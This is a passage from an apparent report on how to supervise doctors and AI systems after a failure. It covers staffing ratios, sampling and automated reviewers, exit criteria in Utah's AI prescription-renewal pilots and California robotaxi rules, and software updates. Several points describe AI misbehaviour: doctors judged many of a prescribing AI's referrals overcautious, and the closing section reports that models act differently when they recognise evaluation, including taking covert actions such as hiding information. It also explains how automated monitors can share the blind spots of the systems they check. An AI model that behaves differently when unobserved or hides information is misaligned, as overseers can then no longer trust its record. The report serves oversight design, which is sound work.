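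Demand peaked at the start of the day, when many operations began together. If the hospital had staggered those starts or brought in extra anaesthetists until 8 a.m., a team with one anaesthetist for every three rooms would have been short on 14% of days instead of 99%, not counting cover for staff breaks. A team with one for every two rooms would never have been short. Emergencies accounted for only about 15% of the time when an anaesthetist was needed, so the hospital could have planned for most of the demand. Epstein and Dexter were testing an earlier French simulation, in which larger groups of rooms had fewer shortages and one anaesthetist with no assigned room prevented many of them.

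In *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, Burns and colleagues (2022) studied 578,815 adults who had major surgery at 23 US hospitals between 2010 and 2017. They matched patients across staffing ratios on health, type of operation and hospital, then compared how often patients died within 30 days or had a major complication.

| Overlapping operations per anaesthetist | Patients who died or had a major complication |
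|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 5.75% |

If the staffing caused the difference, moving from the lightest of these workloads to the heaviest would harm one more patient in every 145. But matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded. For example, a hospital might stretch its anaesthetists on its busiest days, when its surgeons and ward nurses are stretched too. Sachin Kheterpal, one of the researchers, said in University of Michigan IHPI's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* that other studies need to replicate the result.

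QxMD's *Increasing anesthesiologist coverage responsibilities associated with increased surgical patient mortality* notes that the study also excluded operations with much trainee involvement. Its results therefore mostly concern the supervision of qualified staff with no known problem. A doctor returning after a serious error probably needs a supervisor who oversees fewer people at once.

### Closer supervision on hospital wards

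A randomised trial of closer supervision had a less encouraging result. Finn and colleagues (2018), whose trial Ciarkowski summarised, studied 22 senior doctors on the general medical wards of one teaching hospital for nine months. In random order, each senior doctor spent time joining the junior doctors' daily rounds of patients already admitted, and time away from those rounds but available if needed.

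There were 91.1 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days with closer supervision and 107.6 without it. This 15% drop could easily be due to chance, since a rough calculation from the published intervals allows for anything from 44 fewer errors to 11 more. Interns, the most junior doctors, spoke less and felt less efficient when a senior doctor was there. The senior doctors rated the quality of care more highly when they had joined the rounds, although the error rate had not clearly changed, so supervisors' impressions are weak evidence that their supervision works. Ciarkowski cautions that the results come from a single hospital whose training programme emphasises independence.

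The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions. Burns and colleagues found more harm with thinner supervision, with bad outcomes 14% more common at the heaviest anaesthetic workload in the table than at the lightest. Finn and colleagues found no clear benefit from adding supervision on the wards. Errors were 15% less common with closer supervision, but the trial had only 1,259 patients, too few to confirm an effect of that size.

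The work also differs, because an anaesthetist in the room can see a problem and correct it within minutes, while a senior doctor on a ward round mostly hears a discussion. A junior doctor might make the error an hour later, when typing a prescription. An extra supervisor raises the sampling fraction only if they are present when the error happens or look at a record of it afterwards. Neither study measured how soon a supervisor noticed one person's repeat errors.

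### Watching driverless cars and answering their questions

A safety driver supervises one vehicle, and Uber put two people in each car when it returned to testing. Remote staff can cover more vehicles. Their attention limits how many video feeds they can watch continuously, but they can serve many more cars if they only answer questions the cars send, because they spend no time on a car until it sends one.

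In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. The companies, including the driverless truck operator Aurora (2026), described the work but gave few numbers. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff help a vehicle, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* by Markey's office.

| Company | What remote staff do | What it disclosed about workload |
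|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer a car's requests for advice | About 70 people on duty for over 3,000 cars |
| Tesla | Answer requests from cars and riders, and can drive a stuck car at up to 10 mph | About 7.5 hours of active work per shift |
| Zoox | Monitor the fleet and guide a car when it asks | Makes fewer cars available if staff are too busy |
| Aurora | Advise a truck when it asks | 12-hour shifts |
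| May Mobility | Approve or suggest unusual manoeuvres | A 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
| Motional | Approve a car's plan or suggest another | Tracks how long staff take to connect and to resolve a request |
| Nuro | Give limited input when a vehicle is uncertain | Nothing specific |

Waymo's figures work out to 43 cars per person, but many of those cars are parked or charging. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the fleet drives over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If moving cars average 15 miles per hour, about 1,600 are moving at once, or 23 for each person on duty. At 20 miles per hour, the ratio would be 17 to one. The true ratio also varies over the day, and Waymo keeps the exact figure confidential.

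One person can serve that many cars because each request is short. The number of cars per person is the number of seconds a person spends on requests each hour, divided by the seconds of help each car needs per hour. If each car asked for help twice an hour, each request took 30 seconds, and staff spent half their time on requests, one person could serve 30 cars (1,800 seconds divided by 60). Waymo wrote in its reply to the senator that a person usually spends only seconds on a request and that the car resolves most of its questions before anyone answers.

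This ratio measures how well Waymo can answer its cars' questions, not catch their errors. Waymo's remote staff are "not passively monitoring a vehicle or group of vehicles", so they review none of the mistakes that a car doesn't recognise, however many people are on duty. Staff can also answer a question wrongly, as happened with the school bus in January 2026. Waymo judges them on speed as well as correctness, which could encourage hasty answers.

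A company can also increase the number of cars per supervisor by reducing how often the cars request help. Waymo reports a large fall in requests per mile. The fall is an improvement if the software now handles those situations correctly, but requests would also fall if it assigned higher confidence to wrong decisions. After an index failure, a company needs to check a sample of the situations in which the cars no longer request help.

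### Legal limits on the ratio

China's 2023 guidelines allowed one remote worker to monitor at most three fully driverless taxis and required a safety operator on board less automated ones, according to IoT World Today's *China Reveals Self-Driving Vehicles Safety Guidelines*. Human Progress reports that China has since loosened the limit. The national rules are still developing. Public comment on a mandatory safety standard closed in April 2026, but Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) describes Chinese regulation as fragmented.

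A strict limit on how many cars one person supervises makes more sense if remote staff may have to drive. According to Stanford CIS, remote drivers for Baidu's Apollo Go service steer, brake and accelerate cars that need help. A person doing that can't help a second car at the same time. If Waymo had to keep one person on duty for every three cars in its fleet, it would need 1,000 people on duty instead of 70.

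California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced licensing and training standards for remote drivers and assistants, and a requirement that companies respond to calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. When officials close an area in an emergency, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The announcement included no limit on how many cars one person may supervise, although the department can limit the size of a company's fleet.

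A time limit has an advantage over a fixed ratio because it makes a company add staff when calls become longer or more frequent. But California's 30-second limit applies to calls from police and firefighters, not to questions from a car. Neither it nor a fixed ratio requires anyone to look for unreported errors.

The US has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Markey's office. An industry group published a voluntary best practice in 2023, and Waymo hired the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit its programme against it.

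### Calculating the number of reviewers

If people are going to look for errors, the number needed at any moment follows from the amount of work:

supervisors = systems × cases per hour × *q* × minutes per review ÷ 60

Suppose a company returns 100 AI agents to service after an index failure. Each agent takes 30 consequential actions an hour, such as issuing a refund or changing a customer's record. A review takes two minutes, and reviewers notice 70% of the errors they look at (*s* = 0.7). The last column uses the earlier result that the expected number of errors up to and including the first catch is 1/(*qs*).

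| Share of actions reviewed | Reviewers needed at once | Errors up to the first catch |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 50 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 10 | 14 |
| 1% | 1 | 143 |

Halving the number of reviewers doubles the number of errors made before reviewers catch one. In this example, the two numbers always multiply to about 143, so a company can find how many reviewers it needs by dividing 143 by the number of errors it could tolerate before a catch.

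Quicker reviews can help when people check only a sample of actions. If reviewers spent one minute instead of two and their sensitivity fell from 0.7 to 0.5, ten people could check 20% of the actions, and the expected number of errors would fall from 14 to 10. In general, quicker reviews help if sensitivity falls by a smaller proportion than the time per review. But when a person must approve every action, each error they miss takes effect, so slower reviews may be worth the extra staff.

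The formula gives a minimum, because reviewers need breaks and some spare time, and agents that work at night need reviewers at night. May Mobility's remote staff do just under seven hours of active work per shift. At five shifts a week, keeping one such seat filled around the clock takes almost five employees, so ten seats need about 49 and 100 need nearly 490.

Reviewers' spare time matters most when an action must wait for approval. Ten reviewers are just enough for the 10% sample if actions arrive at perfectly regular intervals, but the queue will keep growing if they arrive at random. A standard queueing formula that assumes random arrivals and random review times gives an average wait of 82 seconds with 11 reviewers, 27 seconds with 12 and five seconds with 14.

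These figures assume that all the reviewers share one queue. If each reviewer instead handled a fixed group of agents and was as busy as a member of the team of 11, the average wait would be 20 minutes. The French simulation found a similar advantage in large groups of operating rooms, where anaesthetists could cover for one another.

### Speed and shared faults

An AI system works so quickly that it makes the same number of errors in far less time than a doctor. Suppose the agents make an error in one action out of 1,000. Together, they make three errors an hour, so a supervisor who reviewed 10% of their actions would be expected to first catch an error after about 4.8 hours. A doctor with the same error rate and 20 patients a day would make an error once every 50 working days, and a supervisor who read 10% of that doctor's charts would need about 700 working days, or almost three years,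 to catch one. In both cases, errors would affect about 14 people by the time the supervisor caught one.

Because of this speed, the company also has to act faster. If a reviewer reports an error at 6 p.m. and a manager stops the agents at 9 a.m. the next day, the agents will make another 45 errors overnight, three times as many as they made before the reviewer caught one. The doctor would probably make none in that time. A company with reviewers on duty at night therefore also needs someone on duty who can stop the agents.

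Shared faults can make supervision easier. If 100 doctors each had a different bad habit, supervisors reading 10% of their charts would have to catch each doctor separately, and about 1,400 patients would suffer an error in the meantime. If 100 copies of an AI agent have the same fault, catching it in one copy reveals it in all of them, after about 14 errors in total.

That only helps if someone stops all the copies. A reviewer who corrects one refund and moves on to the next case has protected only one customer. The review form should therefore include a question about whether other copies could make the same error, and the reviewer should be able to pause them all. But the copies may have different instructions, tools or data, so a fault may show up in only some of them.

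When agents share a fault, a fixed team of reviewers also becomes less adequate as the number of agents grows. Ten reviewers can check 300 actions an hour whether the company runs 100 agents or 1,000, so the expected time until they first catch an error caused by the shared fault is 4.8 hours in both cases. But in that time, 1,000 agents would make about 143 errors instead of 14. If the company reports only how many hours it takes to catch an error, its supervision could appear unchanged while the number of people harmed rises tenfold.

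Copies can also need help all at once, like the operating rooms in Philadelphia at the start of the day. Nearly 100 Apollo Go robotaxis stalled together in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 in a system failure, according to Caixin Global's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026). In mid-April, three government ministries ordered safety improvements across the industry. If 100 of Waymo's cars asked for help at the same moment, its 70 people could take one each and 30 cars would wait. A company that staffs for an average hour will have too few people for such a failure, so its systems need a way to stop safely while they wait. A car has to find somewhere to pull over, while an agent can usually leave the action undone.

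A staged return uses the same reviewers more effectively. Suppose the company starts with ten agents instead of 100. They take 300 actions an hour, so ten reviewers can check every one. If the fault is still there, the reviewers can expect to catch it after the same 4.8 hours, but the agents will have made about 1.4 errors by then instead of 14.

### Reviewing every relevant encounter

The company can also concentrate review on relevant encounters, the situations in which the index failure could recur. Suppose an agent refunded the wrong customer, and refunds make up 1% of all actions. The 100 agents issue 30 refunds an hour, which one person can review. Two more people could review 2% of the other actions to look for different errors. The three reviewers would catch the first wrong refund after an average of 1.4 wrong refunds, compared with 48 if they chose actions purely at random.

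A refund may take longer to check than an ordinary action because the reviewer has to compare the payment with the customer's account. If each check takes ten minutes, 30 refunds an hour would require five reviewers. That would bring the total to seven, still far fewer than the 100 needed to check every action.

The company should search for refunds in the payment system, because an agent may have described a refund as a price correction. If the search misses one wrong refund in ten, only the 2% random sample would catch those. The sample is therefore worth keeping even when the search seems to work well, although it would take an average of 71 such errors to catch one.

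Reviewers also find errors more often when they check refunds. If all the errors in the earlier example were wrong refunds, one refund in ten would be wrong, compared with one action in 1,000 overall. Reviewers should then miss fewer of them, because people tend to overlook errors that are rare.

### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer, usually another AI model or a set of fixed rules, can check every action for little extra cost, which raises the sampling fraction to 100%. People then review only the actions it flags. Suppose it flags 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct actions. It would produce about 152 flags an hour, enough work for five people. If they notice 70% of the errors among those flags, the combined sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, and the first catch comes after 1.8 errors on average. If the same five people reviewed actions at random instead, the first catch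 would come after 29 errors on average.

But only about 1.6% of those flags would be real errors, and reviewers who see dozens of false alarms for each real one may start dismissing them. If reviewers' sensitivity fell to 50%, they would make their first catch after 2.5 errors on average, still far sooner than with random review.

A more serious problem is that the automated reviewer may have the same blind spots as the system it checks. If both use the same AI model, or models trained on much the same data, they may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. A reviewer with an average sensitivity of 80% could then catch every error of most kinds but none of one particular kind. If the repeat error is of that kind, the reviewer will miss every instance, however many actions it checks.

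Such errors are likely to be common after a fix. Engineers test the corrected system before they return it to service and remove the errors they find, so the errors that remain are mostly ones the tests missed. If the company builds its automated reviewer from the same tests, the reviewer will tend to miss them too, even if it did well on a broader set of planted errors.

A second automated reviewer with the same blind spots would catch few errors that the first one missed. Human pairs have a milder form of this problem, as the nurses' double checks showed.

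One check can also depend on another. All seven companies told Markey's office that their driving systems would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. But a system that requests help, as Waymo's did in the January 2026 school-bus error, may have little basis for rejecting the answer.

A company can make its automated reviewer more independent by using a model from a different developer and, more importantly, by giving it different evidence. For refunds, a simple rule that compares the recipient's account number with the one on the original payment may work better than an AI model that reads the agent's explanation. The rule would miss most errors other than a wrong account number, but a mistaken explanation from the agent wouldn't affect its result.

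People should also check a random sample of the actions that the automated reviewer did not flag. A 1% sample would take one more person. If the automated reviewer never catches a certain kind of error, that person would find the first one after an average of 143 such errors. This is slow, but without it the company might never discover the blind spot. Before the agents return to service, the company can also plant errors that closely resemble the index failure and count how many the automated reviewer misses, which can reveal the blind spot sooner.

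### The cost of close review

Close review can remove nearly all of the reason for using an AI system. A self-driving taxi with a safety driver, for example, still needs one person per car. Salvador (2026) reports in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* that the driver can account for more than half of the total cost of a conventional taxi. She describes a 2024 study by Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, who estimated that robotaxis could cut frontline taxi jobs by 57% to 76%. The saving depends on how many vehicles each worker can support, and it shrinks if the cars often need help.

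Waymo has 70 remote assistance workers on duty for 400,000 rides a week, so each supports about 34 rides an hour. If an hour of their time cost $50, remote assistance would add about $1.50 to the cost of each ride. With one worker for every three cars in the fleet, it would add $21. Few robotaxi services could afford that permanently, especially since their rides still cost more than conventional ride-hailing.

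For other AI systems, the labour saved under full review depends on how long it takes to check an action compared with doing it by hand. If a person needs ten minutes to process a refund and two minutes to check one, a company that reviews everything still saves 80% of the labour. If checking takes as long as doing the work, full review saves no labour, and the company has to review only a sample of actions or only the relevant encounters.

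Close review after a return also need not take more of the reviewers' time in total. If one action in 1,000 is an error and reviewers catch 70% of the errors they check, they can expect to check about 1,430 actions before they catch the first one. That takes 48 hours of their combined time, whether 100 people do it in half an hour or ten people do it in most of a working day. If they find no errors, they need about 4,300 reviews, or 143 hours, to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000. Both totals are the same whatever share of the actions they review. Reviewing a larger share mainly reduces the number of people who suffer an error before the company has either result.

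A company is unlikely to hire 100 people for an hour, and one hour of work might not include the conditions in which the fault appears. Starting with ten agents avoids both problems, because ten people can review all of the agents' work over a couple of days. The company loses whatever the other 90 agents would have earned in the meantime, but if it returned quickly to full service, much of the harm from any repeat errors would fall on its customers.

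## When restrictions should be loosened, extended or made permanent

After a doctor or AI system has handled a run of cases without repeating the error, someone has to decide whether to reduce supervision or lift a restriction. An exit criterion is a condition, set in advance, that the doctor or system must meet first. For these criteria, hospitals, boards and regulators count cases, months, miles or patients, but few count the situations in which the original error could recur.

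### Case counts and fixed terms for doctors

Santa Monica-UCLA Medical Center's *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation* (2008) requires at least five cases for new doctors in every listed specialty except radiation oncology, which requires two. After five cases without an error, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is 45%, and after two it is 78%. When a doctor's care has raised concerns, the department or the Credentials Committee sets individual requirements instead. The hospital also requires a proctor to watch the doctor perform certain procedures. If the index failure happened during one of those procedures, every proctored case of that procedure is a relevant encounter.

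The hospital doesn't count a case as proctored if the proctor stops it to protect the patient. UCSF Medical Center similarly counts only successful procedures. A doctor could therefore meet the minimum with five good cases, even if a proctor had to stop three earlier ones. The committee may hear about the stopped cases only because the department chair must also report on the doctor's performance.

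CPEP, which retrains doctors for licensing boards, checks their competence in two steps, as *Competence Assessment and Structured Educational Remediation* explains. First, the local specialist who taught the doctor and CPEP's associate medical director must agree that the doctor has met the learning goals and shown competence in the weak areas. Then a doctor from the same specialty who took no part in the retraining reads more charts to confirm that the care meets the standard. The outside check helps because a teacher who has met the doctor twice a month for a year may want the doctor to pass. But the study doesn't give the number of charts, and even if 30 charts showed no problems, the 95% upper limit on the rate of problems would be 9.5%.

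Boards usually set monitoring terms in months. Twelve of the 13 retrained doctors in CPEP's study spent at least 18 months in monitoring, which would produce about 88 charts at the group's average pace. If all 88 were clean, the upper limit on the doctor's failure rate would be 3.3%. But a doctor with the group's 3% failure rate has only a 7% chance of producing 88 clean charts, so a board that insisted on a spotless record would extend almost everyone's term. For general quality of care, boards need a rule that allows a few failing charts, such as Wald's test.

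Eighteen months may be far too short to test for the original failure. If 2% of charts involve an allergic patient who needs an antibiotic, as in the earlier example, the reviewer would see about two such patients. Two cases without an error don't rule out an error rate of 78%.

An extension is also unlikely to help much if nothing else changes. Silverberg, Weizberg and colleagues (2015), in *What is the Prevalence and Success of Remediation of Emergency Medicine Residents?*, surveyed 126 US training programmes that had placed 351 residents in remediation over three years. About 60% succeeded, 9% failed and 31% were still in remediation. Those who succeeded spent an average of 8.0 months in remediation, and those who failed spent 9.9. Programme directors probably gave struggling residents more time, so the extra months may not have caused the failures. Still, a board that extends a doctor's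 term should also change the teaching, the supervision or what the doctor may do.

### Test miles in California

Under rules the California DMV adopted in April 2026, a manufacturer of self-driving vehicles must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to offer commercial service. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

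If a car drove 50,000 miles without a particular error, the upper limit on the error's rate would be about one per 17,000 miles. Waymo's whole fleet drives a combined total of about 24,000 miles every hour, so at that limit it could make about three such errors every two hours. The 50,000 miles is also only an amount of testing, so a manufacturer can complete it even if its cars make errors.

The mileage also doesn't measure how many relevant encounters the cars have had. Waymo's cars drive about ten miles for each ride. If they meet a stopped school bus on one trip in 10,000, as in the earlier example, a 50,000-mile test has only about a 39% chance of including one or more such encounters. A manufacturer could partly fill this gap in its safety case with staged or simulated encounters.

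The DMV's power to set targeted limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather is more useful after a failure. For example, the DMV could let a company return to one stretch of freeway with 50 cars and add more only after those cars had handled enough work zones.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has published one of the most detailed plans for reducing supervision of an AI system. In January 2026, the state let the company Doctronic use a chatbot to renew existing prescriptions, which normally requires a licensed professional. This was a first release, but the same stages could be used to return a system to service after a failure.

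News reports disagreed about how many renewals doctors must review. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) cited a Politico report that Doctronic required doctors to check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Fortune (2026) also reported 250 per category, while The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported 250 overall.

The plan attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) bases its review stages on the total number of patients, with no separate count for each class. Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards. They then review 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic may be following the stricter rule of counting each class separately, but the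 agreement doesn't require it.

The difference between requiring 250 prescriptions per class and 250 in total matters most for risky drugs. The agreement permits about 190 drugs in nine classes, so 250 per class would come to 2,250. Only five of the drugs are blood thinners, which can cause dangerous bleeding. If patients requested every drug equally often, 250 renewals in total would include about seven for blood thinners. After seven renewals without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is 35%, compared with 1.2% after 250.

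The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum scores. Utah did set them in its second pilot, with Legion, a company that renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests (at most four disagreements) and more than 99% of the next 1,000 (at most nine) before Legion moves to monthly sampling.

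The table compares these criteria, assuming a clean record for all except Legion. For Legion, it uses the maximum number of disagreements allowed and counts each one as an error.

| Exit criterion | Upper 95% limit, reviewers notice every error | Upper 95% limit, reviewers notice a third | Counts relevant encounters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hospital cases | 45% | No rate ruled out | Only for some procedures |
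| 18 months of chart review, about 88 charts | 3.3% | 10% | No |
| 50,000 test miles | 1 per 17,000 miles | 1 per 5,600 miles | No |
| Doctronic, first 250 patients | 1.2% | 3.6% | No |
| Legion, first 250 requests | 3.6% | 11% | Partly, by limiting the drugs |
| Legion, next 1,000 requests | 1.6% | 4.7% | Partly, by limiting the drugs |

### Doctronic's first results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals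 overcautious.

Doctronic would fail Legion's 98% test on either figure, but the test may be a poor one. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. If two competent doctors disagree about 9% of renewals, even a perfect AI system would fail. Utah needs to count clear errors, ideally graded by how much harm they could do, and it has begun to do so. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* listed no serious safety incidents and no disagreement rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk".

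The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because a second opinion could overturn an objection but not an approval. The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a new kidney problem, the doctor might see nothing wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that the pharmacy records Doctronic consults lack laboratory results and notes from recent visits. The office recommended that Doctronic ask patients for access to their full records, which patients could refuse. Giving the reviewing doctors those records would probably raise their sensitivity more than asking them to read the AI's summary twice.

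These results imply about 720 recommended renewals per 1,000 requests. The first doctor questioned about 65 of these, and about 22 had neither doctor's approval. In the agreement's final phase, doctors would see at most a tenth of renewals, and only after the pharmacy had received the prescription. Many of the questioned renewals were probably harmless, but the results don't yet support moving to that phase. Doctronic's own doctors also did the reviews, though the state has started an independent evaluation.

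The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, but Utah had approved more companies. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

### A step-down schedule

If reviewers notice every error, finding none in 300 relevant encounters puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1%. If they notice only a third of errors, as the doctors who checked AI-drafted replies did, the limit is about 3%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 900 relevant encounters with no errors found. A company that hasn't tested its reviewers should assume they notice only a third of errors.

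The schedule below applies this to the earlier AI agents, which refunded the wrong customer and now issue 30 refunds an hour between them.

| Stage | What people check | Clean refunds needed to move on | Sensitivity assumed | If reviewers find a wrong refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full approval | Every refund, before payment | 900 | One third | Pause refunds by all copies, fix the fault, and raise the total to 1,420 |
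| Sampled review | A random 20%, within a day of payment | 900 more checked, out of about 4,500 issued | One third | Pause refunds, fix the fault and return to full approval |
| Routine monitoring | A random 5%, plus every complaint | No further stage | One third, unless planted errors show otherwise | Pause refunds, fix the fault and return to full approval |

If the agents issue another wrong refund after the first fix, the company permanently restricts them, either by stopping them from issuing refunds or by having a person approve each one.

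After full approval, the limit on the error rate is 1%. If the agents also pass sampled review, the combined limit is 0.5%. With less checking, errors take longer to catch. By the time the same reviewers caught one, an average of 15 wrong refunds would have occurred in sampled review, and 60 in routine monitoring. The company may find out sooner if customers complain quickly.

The agents could complete the first two stages in 180 hours, or seven and a half days. That's probably too fast, because errors may cluster at the end of the month or during a sale. The company should also require at least four weeks in each stage. A robotaxi returning after a school-bus error would need to spend at least four weeks of term time in each stage.

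The higher total after an error follows Littlewood and Wright's advice to keep the failure in the record and give no credit for the fix. The total of 1,420 includes the clean refunds before the error. If the fix changes nothing, agents that get 1% of refunds wrong would have a 92% chance of a second caught error, and so a permanent restriction, before they left full approval. Agents that get 0.1% wrong would have a 7% chance. Permanently restricting some fairly good agents is a real drawback, but they could still do most of the work under permanent approval.

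This zero-tolerance rule suits only errors that a competent worker should almost never make. For more common errors, the supervisor can use Wald's test or a CUSUM chart instead.

The schedule also has to change for doctors because they have so few relevant encounters. If 2% of a general practitioner's 400 monthly appointments are with allergic patients who need an antibiotic, the doctor has eight relevant encounters a month, and reaching 900 would take more than nine years. If the supervisor checked the allergy field in all eight charts each month and missed almost nothing, 59 clean encounters would bring the limit below 5% in just over seven months. A board that wants a limit of 1% would have to wait about three years, or it could end the general monitoring and keep one narrow safeguard, such as a pharmacist's check of every antibiotic the doctor prescribes.

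Some kinds of cases are so rare that a permanent restriction makes more sense than a test. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and similar drugs from the list of drugs Doctronic can renew. If patients requested every drug equally often, Doctronic would need about 57,000 renewals to reach 300 for flecainide. Few patients lose out if a doctor continues to renew it.

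For three drugs that prevent clots, the office proposed asking patients about bleeding before every renewal and sending any worrying answer to a doctor. Patients would start with a 30-day supply, see a doctor at about day 90, and have a doctor's review twice a year after that. For long-term prednisone, a steroid, the first visit would be at day 60, with further visits every quarter. These conditions target the renewals in which an error would do the most harm, which a random 5% sample would rarely include.

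### Who should decide

A supervisor should be able to tighten a restriction alone but should need someone else's agreement to lift one. A mistaken pause usually causes some delay, but wrongly lifting a restriction can harm many people before anyone notices. Santa Monica-UCLA Medical Center already works roughly this way. A proctor may step in to protect a patient, but only the Medical Staff Executive Committee can end the proctoring.

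The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can change or cancel the state's prescription-renewal pilot, while the medical board can only advise. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026), and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That was a reasonable answer for the first phase, but it won't apply once prescriptions reach pharmacies before a doctor has seen them.

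*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme. AI specialists can judge whether a sample is large enough, but they need doctors to tell them which disagreements are dangerous. The state has since formed a working group with the medical board and an advisory group that includes clinicians. It would be better to give some of those clinicians a vote on each change of phase.

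A regulator can also be too cautious, because the public will blame it for a repeat error but seldom for patients' longer waits for medicine. The American College of Physicians objects to any renewal that a doctor doesn't review at the time. Under that rule, doctors would have to approve every renewal indefinitely, whatever the evidence showed. Setting numerical thresholds in advance protects against both too much caution and too much leniency. If a system meets the thresholds and the regulator still refuses to release it from supervision, the regulator should have to explain why in writing.

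If the board doesn't act, a doctor's fixed term of probation can run out while the doctor's error rate is still unknown. Under Utah's agreement with Doctronic, by contrast, the company's permission lapses after 12 months. After a serious failure, it is safer for permission to lapse when nobody makes a decision, especially where officials are busy, as they may be in Utah, where the state's presentation to the medical board mentioned about 40 proposals for new pilots.

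### When a software update restarts the count

A doctor's clean record is useful because the same person will treat the next patient. An AI company can replace a model overnight, and the old version's record may be a poor guide to how the new one will behave. Even a routine update can be dangerous, as when an ordinary release introduced the software behind Waymo's school-bus errors.

Doctronic may soon face this problem. After doctors judged 31% of the AI's referrals overcautious, Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would change the decision the doctors had been checking, but the agreement's phases are based on the number of patients, regardless of software version. A company could therefore collect 250 reviews of a cautious system and then automate a less cautious one. Michelle Mello of Stanford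 warns in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* that vendors may make significant changes after approval without the same scrutiny. Utah's AI office says it isn't rushing to make the system less cautious.

The count should restart after any update unless the company shows that the update couldn't change what the system does in a relevant encounter. One way to show this is to run the new version on stored cases. If the refund agents' new version makes the same decision as the old one in all 900 refunds from full approval, the upper limit on the share of decisions that changed is about 0.3%. Adding this to the old limit of 1% gives a limit of about 1.3% for the new version, with at least 90% confidence. The company could then reasonably start the new version in sampled review. If any decisions differ, people should examine those cases, and the new version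 should start in full approval.

Testing the new version on stored cases works less well for a car, because braking earlier changes what happens next. It also can't show how the new version handles situations missing from those cases. For those situations, the company still needs to start with a few cars or agents.

The company can install urgent updates, such as security fixes, at once and then return the system to full approval for a while. But if it releases a new version every week and each stage lasts four weeks, the system will never leave full approval. The company would then have to update the part that handles refunds less often or keep paying for reviewers.

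Failures should stay on the record even when the clean cases no longer count. Doctors' failures also stay on their records when they change hospitals. A company's failures are evidence about its engineers and tests as well as about one version of its software. After Waymo's two unsuccessful returns to freeways, a regulator has good reason to ask for more evidence about the next version than it would about a new company's first.

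### Behaviour under observation

A clean record under supervision can also mislead if the doctor or system behaves differently when nobody is watching. CPEP's failure rate of 3% comes from doctors who knew that someone would read their charts. At Santa Monica-UCLA Medical Center, doctors must tell the proctor about each case that needs evaluation. A careful doctor may make just as few errors when unsupervised, but we can't tell that from these records.

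A language model may find clues in its instructions or in the cases themselves about whether anyone will review its work, whereas driving software usually cannot tell whether a trip will be reviewed. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real use. The best model scored 0.83, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, while people scored 0.92. Today's models are more capable and may well do better.

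A clean test record can overstate how well a model will behave in real use, because models can behave better when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding information from users, when they were more aware of being evaluated. The researchers designed the situations to tempt the models, so the results don't show how often an ordinary refund agent would take covert actions.

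Companies should therefore give the system the same instructions at every stage, with no mention of a reviewer, and choose cases for review only after the system has acted. Planted cases should look like real ones. A doctor's supervisor can choose charts at random from the previous three months, so nobody knows in advance which ones will be reviewed.

Even with these precautions, a change in behaviour is hard to detect. Suppose reviewers find ten errors in 1,000 cases under full approval and 20 in 1,000 under sampled review. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. That justifies checking more cases, but it isn't enough to conclude that the system has been hiding its errors. Given this doubt, it is better to keep some random review permanently.

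### What a long restriction costs

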